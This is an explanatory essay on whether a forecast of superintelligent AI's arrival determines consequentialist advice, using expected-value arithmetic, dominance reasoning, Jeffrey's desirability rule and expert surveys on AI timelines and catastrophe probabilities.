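# Whether the probability of superintelligent AI tells a consequentialist what to do

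## What the question asks and how expected value answers it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet, but people have long forecast machines of roughly this kind. In 1960, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" (quoted in Dominitz and Manski 2025, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*). Forecasters now tend to give a probability instead of a flat prediction, and many of them then advise that governments should ban superintelligence, that companies should speed it up, or that young people should save less or change career. Whether a probability alone can support such advice depends partly on facts about AI, but mostly on how beliefs and values combine in a decision.

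Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is an 80% chance that someone will build superintelligence, but Ana wants a ban and Ben wants the work to go faster. They may have read the same evidence, and neither has made an arithmetic error. Ana thinks superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe, while Ben thinks it would probably go well. Learning the other's estimate would give neither a reason to change position, since both estimates are 80%. Each recommendation must therefore also depend on some further belief or value.

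### Judging acts by their consequences

Suppose Ana and Ben are both consequentialists. They believe that acts are right or wrong only according to how good their consequences are, compared with those of the alternatives. Portmore's *Consequentialism* describes the core of this view as a ranking of outcomes, with the moral status of an act rising with the rank of its outcome, and adds that consequentialists disagree about most of the rest. They disagree about what makes an outcome good, for example, so we don't yet know what Ana and Ben value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The theory is absurd, but it is consequentialist, and someone who held it would want to know how superintelligence would affect the number of goats there.

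Many consequentialists are maximisers, who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Satisficers require only that the consequences be good enough. Satisficing is no more help than maximising to someone who has only a forecast of whether superintelligent AI will arrive, because "good enough" is also a level of value, and an 80% chance of arrival does not determine that level.

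A more important split is over whether an act's rightness depends on its actual or expected results. In the encyclopedia's example, Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, the bus crashes in a freak accident, and the teenager dies. If actual results decide the matter, Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly. On that view, the rightness of a ban on superintelligence depends on how things would actually turn out, not on anyone's forecast. Other consequentialists look to the results that the agent foresaw, or could have foreseen with more care, or that were objectively likely whether or not the agent could tell. They therefore have to say whose 80% counts. A number that Ana picked up at a party may not make her action right if ten minutes' thought would have changed it.

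Whatever makes an act right, someone choosing now has only probabilities to go on. The usual approach is to compare expected values. An act's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism* gives the example of a doctor choosing between a procedure that causes ten minutes of pain for certain and one that causes no pain with probability 0.9 and twenty minutes with probability 0.1. The expected pain is ten minutes for the first procedure and two for the second, so the doctor should choose the second, and that choice is correct even if the patient ends up with twenty minutes of pain.

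Expected-value reasoning has three parts that are worth keeping separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists them as a function that assigns numbers to consequences according to how good they are, a function that assigns probabilities to events, and a rule for combining the two. The probability that superintelligent AI will arrive is only one of the probabilities the second function assigns. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, still the best-known account of choice under uncertainty, also separates people's beliefs about states of the world from their desires about outcomes.

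Most consequentialists offer their principle as a standard of rightness, not as a method for making decisions, so nobody has to calculate expected value before every act. Similarly, an investor can measure success by total return and still do best by buying an index fund without thinking about it. Expected value is useful even to someone who never calculates it, because it shows which premises a recommendation needs. A duty-based view could reject this standard and forbid building superintelligence whatever the expected value, for instance because builders may not gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it, just as most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give organs to five dying ones.

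### What the 80% is a probability of

Ana's 80% is a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. It is not a frequency, because nobody can count how often civilisations like ours have built superintelligence. It is closer to the judgment of the mountaineer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), who has weather statistics for the region but must decide how far they apply to the day of the climb.

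One traditional way to measure a person's credence is to look at their choices. If Ana would rather stake a prize on rain tomorrow than on a coin landing heads, she thinks rain is more than 50% likely. This method works only if the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens, and that assumption is doubtful for superintelligence. Someone who expects extinction has no use for winnings collected afterwards, so they might turn down a bet on an event they consider nearly certain. Measuring a credence this way therefore requires some knowledge of the person's values.

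People confuse at least three different numbers when they discuss forecasts. The first, the arrival probability, is the credence that someone will build superintelligence, by a stated date or ever. The timeframe should be explicit, because 80% by 2035 and 80% at some point in the next thousand years are very different opinions.

That probability is also spread over dates. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026) points out that people who say they have a "two-year timeline" for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can outperform humans at most tasks) rarely say what the two years refer to. They might mean the median, the date by which arrival becomes more likely than not, or the average over only those futures in which AGI arrives. They cannot mean the average over all futures if they give any chance to AGI never arriving, because that average is then undefined.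 The possible meanings can differ widely. If Ana gives 40% to arrival by 2032, 50% by 2040 and 80% ever, her median date is 2040, but half of the probability she gives to arrival falls by 2032. Someone who gives AGI only a 45% chance of ever arriving has no median date.

Finally, there is the probability of catastrophe given arrival, which is where Ana and Ben disagree. The slang term "p(doom)" is meant to refer to this probability, but people also use it for others. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of them: the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, the probability that it does so within 80 to 200 years, the probability that we die shortly after AGI given that it arrives, and the same probability for superintelligence. A commenter on the piece describes a coherent view that a single percentage can't express, because it combines a high figure for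 2100 with a low one for 2030. Its holders think that current language models will not lead to AGI, and that real AGI, when it comes, will be hard to align with human wishes.

Two people can agree on the overall probability of catastrophe from superintelligence and still have reason to act differently. Suppose Carla gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving and a 25% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, while Dev gives it a 25% chance of arriving and an 80% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. Both have a "p(doom)" of 20%. By Carla's estimates, safety research that cuts the chance of catastrophe given arrival by ten percentage points lowers the overall risk by 8 points, while a policy that cuts the chance of arrival by ten points lowers it by only 2.5. By Dev's estimates, the research lowers the risk by 2.5 points and the policy lowers it by 8. If the two efforts cost the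 same and both people care only about lowering the risk, Carla should fund safety research and Dev should lobby for a ban.

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone, makes a similar complaint. He says that people with the same number may have "wildly different models", and he wants "action-conditional doom" instead, meaning the probability of doom if we take a particular action. The post adds that people should at least separate the risk if we build superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the risk all things considered, since the difficulty of the task and the competence of humanity are separate questions. One commenter objects that the techniques will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence, so the first figure may badly overstate the danger. Another thinks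 it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate, but still considers forecasts of dates more useful for decisions, because the probability of an AI takeover depends on what people have to decide.

Even together, the probability of arrival and the probability of catastrophe don't seem to settle the decision, as the behaviour of AI companies illustrates. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had mentioned p(doom) figures of about 10–25% in interviews while their businesses continued developing AI at full speed. This could be coherent, depending on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. If 25% is the probability of catastrophe given arrival and a good outcome is worth +100, arrival has an expected value of 75 − 25 = +50 when a catastrophe is worth −100, but 75 − 250 = −175 when it is worth −1,000. A chief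 executive might also believe that rivals would build the same system a few months later, in which case stopping would change very little.

### Comparing two acts

The whole dependence fits into one formula. Let S be the event that someone builds superintelligence, and let a and b be two acts open to the same agent, such as passing a law and not passing it. Write p_a for the probability of S if the agent does a, and p_b for its probability if the agent does b. Write V(a,S) for the value of the future if the agent does a and superintelligence arrives (itself an average over the many ways in which S could come true), and V(a,not-S) for its value if the agent does a and superintelligence never arrives. V(b,S) and V(b,not-S) are the same for b. Then

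EV(a) = p_a V(a,S) + (1 − p_a) V(a,not-S)

EV(b) = p_b V(b,S) + (1 − p_b) V(b,not-S)

To compare them, imagine a version of act a that leaves the chance of arrival where b leaves it, at p_b. Its expected value would be p_b V(a,S) + (1 − p_b) V(a,not-S). Going from b to this imaginary act, and then from the imaginary act to the real a, gives

EV(a) − EV(b) = p_b[V(a,S) − V(b,S)] + (1 − p_b)[V(a,not-S) − V(b,not-S)] + (p_a − p_b)[V(a,S) − V(a,not-S)]

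The piece that begins with p_b can go by the name of the arrival term. It measures how much better a is than b if superintelligence comes, weighted by the chance that it comes. Safety research does its work here. The piece that begins with (1 − p_b) is the no-arrival term: how much better a is than b if superintelligence never comes, weighted by the chance of that. If a costs money and achieves nothing in a world without superintelligence, this term is negative. The piece that begins with (p_a − p_b) is the shift term. It takes the amount by which a changes the chance of arrival and multiplies it by how much better, or worse, the world is with superintelligence than without it. A successful ban does most of its work here.[^1]

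The date in the definition of S determines which term an effect falls into. If S means "by 2035", a law that delays arrival from 2033 to 2038 lowers p_a, so the delay counts in the shift term. If S means "ever", the same law doesn't change the probability, and the delay changes V(a,S) instead. Either definition gives the same total if it is kept fixed, but it is easy to switch definitions mid-conversation.

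Decision theorists also disagree about how to read p_a. An engineer who accepts a job at an AI company might take the offer as evidence that the industry is growing fast, and become more confident that superintelligence will arrive. But accepting the job did not cause the growth. Causal decision theory leaves such evidence out of p_a because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts it, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". Evidential decision theory includes the evidence by using the ordinary conditional probability. The two readings will usually agree for public policies. The causal reading is the natural one for influence, meaning how much an act changes either the probability of arrival or what follows arrival.

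The probability of arrival alone never determines how the acts rank. Suppose first that two acts, a and b, both leave that probability at p, where p is strictly between 0 and 1. Let a be better than b by an amount g if superintelligence comes, and worse by an amount c if it does not. Then EV(a) − EV(b) = pg − (1 − p)c. Since p and 1 − p are both positive, a large enough g makes a the better act and a large enough c makes b the better act. With p = 0.8 and g = c = 1, a is better by 0.6, but if c rises to 5, b is better by 0.2. Even with p = 0.99, b is better by about 1 when g = 1 and c = 200.

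The remaining acts do change the chance of arrival. If the value of the future depends only on whether superintelligence arrives, the arrival and no-arrival terms are zero, and the difference in expected value is (p_a − p_b) times the amount by which the value of a world with superintelligence exceeds that of a world without it. The act that raises the chance of arrival is better if that amount is positive and worse if it is negative. So for any p and any two acts, there are values on which a is better and values on which b is better.

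Advice based on a forecast depends on a premise about values even when nobody states it, and Ana and Ben are a case where people do not share that premise. One could fairly reply that real people do not pick their values at will, and that nearly everyone ranks human extinction below, say, a cure for cancer. When everybody shares the premise, leaving it out does no harm, which would excuse a lot of advice that looks like a bare inference from a forecast.

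### An example at 80%

Suppose a good outcome of superintelligence is worth +100, a catastrophe −100, and a world without superintelligence 0.

The zero point of these values is arbitrary, and only the distances between outcomes matter. A standard way to measure those distances, from the philosopher Frank Ramsey and later from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to ask how people compare lotteries with sure outcomes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If they consider a three-in-four chance of Cardiff (and otherwise Amsterdam) just as good as a sure trip to Bangkok, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up their scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. By the same method, someone who puts a world without superintelligence at 0 must consider it just as good as a coin toss between the good outcome and the catastrophe.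 Plenty of people would refuse that toss. Someone who would accept the gamble only with at least a 99% chance of the good outcome has to put the catastrophe at −9,900.

For now, the values stay at ±100, and the assumed probability that superintelligence arrives is 0.8. A research project uses resources worth 1 and raises the chance of a good outcome, given arrival, by two percentage points. Shifting two points from catastrophe to a good outcome is worth 0.02 × 200 = 4 if superintelligence arrives, so the project's expected net value is 0.8 × 4 − 1 = +2.2. If the project backfires and lowers the chance of a good outcome by two points, its expected net value is 0.8 × (−4) − 1 = −4.2. Safety research could backfire in this way if, for instance, it made a dangerous system look safe enough to release.

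Next, suppose an act costs nothing and raises the probability of arrival from 0.8 to 0.85. If 60% of arrivals go well, as Ben believes, arrival is worth 60 − 40 = +20 on average, and the act is worth 0.05 × 20 = +1. If 40% go well, as Ana believes, arrival is worth −20, and the act is worth −1. A ban that actually lowered the probability from 0.8 to 0.3 would be worth −10 on Ben's estimate and +10 on Ana's.

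Many real proposals do several of these things at once. Suppose a slowdown directly reduces value by 1 unit, lowers the arrival probability from 0.8 to 0.7, and gives researchers time to raise the share of arrivals that go well from 60% to 65%. Ben should support it, even though he thinks superintelligence is worth having, because the higher share of good arrivals outweighs the lower probability of arrival and the direct loss. If the extra time raises the share only to 61%, he should oppose it.

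| Act, compared with doing nothing (p = 0.8) | Arrival term | No-arrival term | Shift term | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project raises the good share by 2 points, cost 1 | +2.4 | −0.2 | 0 | +2.2 |
| Project lowers the good share by 2 points, cost 1 | −4.0 | −0.2 | 0 | −4.2 |
| Arrival probability up to 0.85, 60% go well | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Arrival probability up to 0.85, 40% go well | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
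| Slowdown to 0.7, good share from 60% to 65%, cost 1 | +7.2 | −0.2 | −3.0 | +4.0 |
| Slowdown to 0.7, good share from 60% to 61%, cost 1 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −2.2 | −1.6 |

Every row starts from the same 80% chance that superintelligent AI arrives. The signs in the last column depend on how the act changes the odds of a good outcome if it arrives, how the act changes the chance of arrival, and what must be given up to do it.

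### When the arrival probability matters and when it drops out

The arrival probability still matters, because it weights the stakes once the other quantities are set. The successful research project has an expected value of 4p − 1 for an arrival probability of p: +2.2 at 80%, +0.6 at 40%, and −0.6 at 10%. Someone who lowered their estimate from 80% to 10% would have a good reason to cancel the project, since its expected value is negative below 25%, the threshold probability for this particular choice.

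When an act changes only the chance of arrival, the probability no longer acts as a weight. The shift term depends on the two probabilities only through their difference, p_a − p_b. If 60% of arrivals go well, raising the probability from 0.80 to 0.85 is worth +1, and so is raising it from 0.10 to 0.15. The level matters only indirectly, because a ban cannot lower the chance of arrival by more than that chance was to begin with, and because the level may well affect how hard the probability is to move. So when Ana and Ben disagree over whether to ban or hurry superintelligence, the 80% they agree on mostly sets an upper limit on how much a ban could achieve.

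The probability also does not affect the choice when one act is better than the other both with and without superintelligence. Suppose a programme of defences against pandemics is worth 3 more than doing nothing if superintelligence comes and 1 more if it does not, and has no effect on whether it comes. Its expected advantage is 3p + (1 − p), which is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so one can choose the programme over doing nothing without a forecast. Decision theorists say that the programme dominates doing nothing. Dominitz and Manski give the usual weak definition, in which an act is dominated if some other act does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Nearly all researchers agree that one should discard dominated acts, as long as identifying them requires no resources.

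The proviso about having no effect on arrival is easy to forget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and wasted effort if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. Suppose passing is worth 10, failing is worth 0, and the effort of studying subtracts 1. Not studying then looks better whether he passes (10 against 9) or fails (0 against −1). But if studying raises the chance of passing from 30% to 90%, it has an expected value of 8, against 3 for not studying. The student has left out the shift term, which is worth 6 here and outweighs the effort of 1. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, uses the same case to illustrate the general requirement that, in an adequate table of acts and states, the agent's choice must not affect which state obtains.

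A laboratory could make the student's mistake by arguing that its restraint achieves nothing if superintelligence is coming and only loses money if it isn't. The argument is sound if the laboratory has no influence on whether superintelligence comes. If it has some, it needs to estimate the shift term, which requires judging how much influence it has and whether arrival would be good or bad. Dominance reasoning still works despite some influence if one act is better in both cases and also moves the chance of arrival in the direction that makes things better, because all three terms then favor that act.

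There is no such shortcut for choosing among acts that nothing dominates. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson's remark that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting", and hold that there are at most reasonable ways to choose. The orthodox way is to maximise expected value, but people do not always do so, and some philosophers think they need not. The best-known evidence is a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents with a draw from 100 tickets. Many people prefer a sure 2,400 dollars to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay 2,500 dollars, 66 pay 2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people also prefer 33 tickets that pay 2,500 dollars to 34 tickets that pay 2,400. The second choice is the first with the 2,400 dollars on the same 66 tickets removed from both options, so no way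 of valuing the money makes both preferences maximise expected value.

Someone with preferences like these might agree with Ben that 60% of arrivals would go well, accept the values of +100 and −100, and still prefer a certain 0 to superintelligence. Defenders of expected value would call that a mistake, or suspect that the person values the catastrophe at much less than −100. The disagreement is about how much weight the worst outcome should get, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on the 80%.

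[^1]: The split depends on which act is the baseline. Weighting the value differences by p_a instead of p_b changes the shift term to use V(b,S) − V(b,not-S), which moves some value between the terms but does not change the total.

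## Expert surveys: how likely arrival is and how good or bad it would be

Ana's estimate that 40% of arrivals would go well and Ben's estimate of 60% are invented, but researchers have been asking AI experts for their estimates for more than fifty years. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual machine "takeover", about half considered the risk negligible and most of the others considered it substantial.

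### What the surveys asked and found

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) recounts Michie's poll and reports a larger survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people, and 170 responded. The respondents were 43 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 72 participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 26 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 29 of the 100 most cited living AI authors.

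The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median respondent also gave a 75% chance that machines far better than every human in most professions would follow within 30 years of HLMI.

For the last main question, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The table gives the average answers.

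| Respondents | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe (extremely bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy conference | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most cited | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

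The overall 18% for existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) depends a lot on who answered. Participants at the AGI conferences gave 42% of the responses and had the highest figure. If each group counted equally, the average would be 14%. Refusals may also have skewed the result. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, wrote back: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses, too few to tell whether the refusals had affected the estimate.

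They concluded that superintelligence is likely to arrive within decades and will quite possibly be bad for humanity, and that this is reason enough to study its impact in advance. Their recommendation depends on how good or bad superintelligence would be, as well as on when it would arrive.

The research group AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys. Its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. It kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, requiring that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mistakenly attributes the older definition to this survey. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. A different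 part of the sample estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Although that sounds like nearly the same event, their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

The 2023 respondents judged outcomes using the same five options, with "human extinction" as the example of an extremely bad one. They gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9% and a median of 5%. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but nearly half of these gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. About 64% of all respondents gave a non-zero probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The spread in the averages therefore comes only partly from disagreement between optimists and pessimists, since most researchers were themselves unsure.

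The newest estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median estimate of the year is 2050. AGI here means a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. In the same survey round, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years.

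LEAP then replaced the five broad options with specific events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and a 2% chance if progress is slow.

None of these questions is exactly about superintelligence. The closest is Müller and Bostrom's follow-up question about machines far better than every human, but they did not ask separately how good or bad those machines would be. The arithmetic below therefore uses their five shares as a substitute for the outcome distribution given superintelligence.

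### Averaging over the ways it could happen

An expected-value calculation needs a value for arrival, but "someone builds superintelligence" covers futures as different as a cure for most diseases and the end of humanity. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a rule for such unspecific claims in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Divide the claim S into mutually exclusive ways in which it could be true, S₁ to Sₙ. Then the desirability of S is

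Des(S) = P(S₁|S) Des(S₁) + P(S₂|S) Des(S₂) + … + P(Sₙ|S) Des(Sₙ)

where P(S₁|S) is the probability of S₁ supposing that S is true. In words, the desirability of a claim is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the claim is true. Jeffrey thought of it as a measure of how welcome the news would be.

Suppose you learn that you have won something in a raffle whose prizes are three mugs worth 4 each and a bicycle worth 400. If each prize is equally likely to be yours, the news is worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 400 = 103, whether your chance of winning was 1% or 90%. Similarly, the value of learning that superintelligence will arrive doesn't depend on how likely its arrival was.

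To apply the rule to Müller and Bostrom's overall shares, suppose the five outcomes are worth +100, +50, 0, −50 and −100, and a world without superintelligence is worth 0. The average is 24 + 14 + 0 − 6.5 − 18 = +13.5, so arrival is good on average. Someone who accepts all of those values except the last, and puts an existential catastrophe at −300, gets 24 + 14 + 0 − 6.5 − 54 = −22.5. The average turns negative once the catastrophe is worse than −175. With the same arrival forecast, an act that raises the chance of arrival by five points, and does nothing else, is worth about +0.7 on the first scale and −1.1 on the second.

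| Average value of arrival | Philosophy conference | AGI conferences | Greek association | 100 most cited | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe worth −100 | +2.5 | +10.5 | +33.5 | +25.5 | +13.5 |
| Catastrophe worth −300 | −33.5 | −37.5 | +21.5 | +9.5 | −22.5 |

On the first scale, all four groups' answers imply that the arrival of superintelligent AI would be good, so their disagreement wouldn't matter to someone deciding whether to hurry it, but on the second scale the disagreement matters a great deal to that decision.

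The calculation requires mean shares, because medians for the five options need not add up to 100%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) cites a 2019 survey of AI researchers in which the medians were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, a total of 75%. The median is also less sensitive to the minority who expect disaster. In the 2023 survey, the median for the worst outcome is little more than half the mean.

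The two scales above differ only in how bad they take a catastrophe to be, but people can also disagree about what makes an outcome good. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Forecasters mostly expect average life satisfaction worldwide to stay nearly flat in both cases. A consequentialist who counts years of life would see a large benefit in rapid progress, while one who counts only reported satisfaction would see almost none and would still have to weigh the higher risk of catastrophe.

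AI researchers don't agree on what to do. When Grace and colleagues asked them in 2023 what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one, and 27% the current speed. They may disagree partly because they estimate the outcomes differently and partly because they hold different values, but the published totals don't separate the two. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Because the surveys used different wording and offered different choices, their results are weak evidence that researchers have changed their minds.

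### Two forecasts with the same average

Even the average value of arrival leaves out information that some decisions need. Ben expects 40% of arrivals to end in catastrophe and values arrival at +20 on the ±100 scale. Suppose Eva expects a good outcome in 20% of arrivals and a neutral outcome (0) in the other 80%. She also values arrival at +20. If they both think superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving, they agree on the value of any act that only changes the chance of arrival.

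They should still fund different projects. Suppose a safety project costs 1 and turns a tenth of catastrophes into good outcomes. On Ben's estimates, that moves four percentage points of probability from −100 to +100, a gain of 8 if superintelligence arrives, so the project is worth 0.8 × 8 − 1 = +5.4. On Eva's estimates, there are no catastrophes to prevent, so the project is worth −1. Now suppose another project costs the same and turns a tenth of neutral outcomes into good ones, perhaps by spreading the benefits more widely. That project is worth +5.4 on Eva's estimates and −1 on Ben's.

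A survey that reported only whether experts expect AI to be good or bad overall would be enough for some decisions about how fast to develop it, but would be little help to someone choosing what kind of work to fund.

### How superintelligence arrives

The weights in Jeffrey's rule are unstable because they depend on how superintelligence comes about. Two companies might race to build it, each skipping tests for fear that the other will finish first. Or several governments might build it together, slowly, with an agreement to stop if something looks wrong. "Someone builds superintelligence" is true in both cases, but the chance of a good outcome probably differs between them.

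Suppose superintelligence goes well in 40% of arrivals through a race and 80% of arrivals under joint control. If a good outcome is worth +100 and a bad one −100, a race arrival is worth −20 on average and a jointly controlled one +60. If the race currently accounts for 70% of the probability of arrival and joint control for the other 30%, then Des(S) = 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 60 = +4, so learning only that superintelligence will arrive would be mildly good news.

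Even though arrival is good news, a laboratory can make things worse by helping superintelligence along. Suppose it sprints, and this adds five percentage points to the chance of arrival, all of them through a race, and leaves the other possibilities as they were. Those five points are worth 0.05 × (−20) = −1. A treaty that added five points through joint control would be worth +3. If the arrival probability starts at 80%, the three-term formula also gives −1 for the sprint, made up of about −1.13 in the arrival term, because the sprint worsens the mix of arrivals, and +0.13 in the shift term.

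Jeffrey's own theory does not permit the laboratory's inference. Under that theory, the laboratory should evaluate the claim that it sprints, using the probabilities appropriate to that claim, and not the desirability of S. The mistake is natural, though, because a survey seems to supply the desirability of S.

News about when superintelligence will arrive can also change the weights. If Ana learns that it will arrive within two years, she may decide there is no time left for a treaty and raise the probability of a race from 70% to 90%. Her estimate of arrival's value then falls from +4 to −12, though she values each outcome the same as before.

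The panel's forecasts fit this picture. They put the chance of catastrophe at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans. The slow scenario does not rule out superintelligence later in the century, so part of the gap is probably a difference between late and early arrival. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and societies have less time to adapt. These are judgments about scenarios that nobody has observed.

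Experts also think precautions change the odds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for 18 of the risks under business as usual, and for five under practical mitigations. Most of these risks don't require superintelligence, but the result supports the general point that the probabilities experts give to outcomes depend on how people respond.

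This makes errors about timing more serious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had greatly underestimated it and AI experts had somewhat underestimated it. If the panel also underestimated progress, its members should give more weight to the rapid scenario, and therefore to the higher risk of catastrophe they attach to it.

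### How finely to divide the outcomes

Splitting arrivals into races and joint projects changed the advice. One could also split races by the number of companies, or joint projects by which governments take part, and it isn't obvious where to stop.

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory of choice came up earlier, called this the problem of small worlds. Ideally, an outcome in his theory describes everything the person cares about, so no remaining uncertainty could make it better or worse. Savage saw that nobody can meet this standard. Someone who took the proverb "look before you leap" literally would have to choose a single plan for their whole life, covering every piece of information they might ever receive. People instead work with a small world, a simplified model that ignores most distinctions. For example, someone choosing a car treats "owning a convertible" as an outcome, although its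 value depends on the weather, the repair bills and much else.

Savage hoped that a well-chosen small world would lead to the same choice as the full one. He thought the danger of being misled was remote, but admitted that he had no practical test for telling good small worlds from bad ones. This is a problem for anyone using a survey with five options, because those options are also a small world.

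A coarse division of outcomes can mislead. Suppose someone valued the option "extremely bad", which has an 18% share, at −100 because they had extinction in mind. On reflection, they assign 15 of the 18 percentage points to extinction and the other three to a future of vast and lasting suffering, which they value at −1,000. The option's contribution falls from −18 to −15 − 30 = −45, and the average for arrival falls from +13.5 to −13.5, even though the probabilities of the five options have not changed.

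In Jeffrey's theory, probabilities and desirabilities both attach to claims, coarse or fine, and the desirability of a coarse claim is always the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of the finer claims it covers. "Extremely bad" should therefore have had the value (15 × (−100) + 3 × (−1,000)) / 18 = −250. With −250 in place of −100, the five-option calculation also gives −13.5. A person whose coarse values are correct averages will get the same answer however finely they divide the outcomes.

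This removes Savage's need for a complete description of the world. It is still difficult in practice, because few people know the correct averages, and dividing an option further is often how they discover that their first value was wrong. The −250 also depends on a probability judgment, that three of the 18 points belong to lasting suffering, so it no longer reflects only what the person values. Two people could agree completely about how bad extinction and suffering are and still put different values on "extremely bad". For the same reason, the value someone puts on "superintelligence arrives" can change whenever they learn something about how it would arrive.

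### What respondents put into each option

The obvious objection to using these surveys is that each respondent has to decide what the options mean. If humans survived but permanently lost control to machines, one researcher might call that outcome "extremely bad" and another might call it "on balance bad".

Suppose two respondents have identical beliefs: a 10% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of permanent loss of control, and an 80% chance of a neutral outcome. Both value extinction and loss of control at −300, so the expected value of arrival is −60 for each of them. But the first classifies loss of control as "extremely bad" and reports 20% for that category, while the second classifies it as "on balance bad" and reports 10% for each category. An analyst who averages their answers and values "extremely bad" at −300 and "on balance bad" at −50 gets 0.15 × (−300) + 0.05 × (−50) = −47.5,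 instead of the −60 that both respondents' beliefs imply. A larger sample would not remove this error, because it comes from how respondents classify outcomes.

"More or less neutral" has a similar problem, since respondents have to decide what to compare the outcome with. Neutral could mean no better or worse than life today or than the future without advanced AI. Someone who expects a nuclear war in a future without advanced AI might call a merely peaceful future a great improvement. An expected-value calculation needs the comparison with the future without advanced AI, and Müller and Bostrom did not specify it.

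There is some evidence that such differences affect the numbers. Besides the five-option question, Grace and colleagues gave each participant one of three questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The means were between 14% and 19%, compared with 9% for "extremely bad" in the five-option question. The five-option figure was lower even though only that question tells respondents to assume that HLMI exists, which might be expected to raise it. Perhaps some respondents put disempowerment under "on balance bad", or dividing 100% among five options pulls each share toward the middle. The highest mean, 19%, was for extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. The mean for any AI cause, which includes loss of control, was only 16%.

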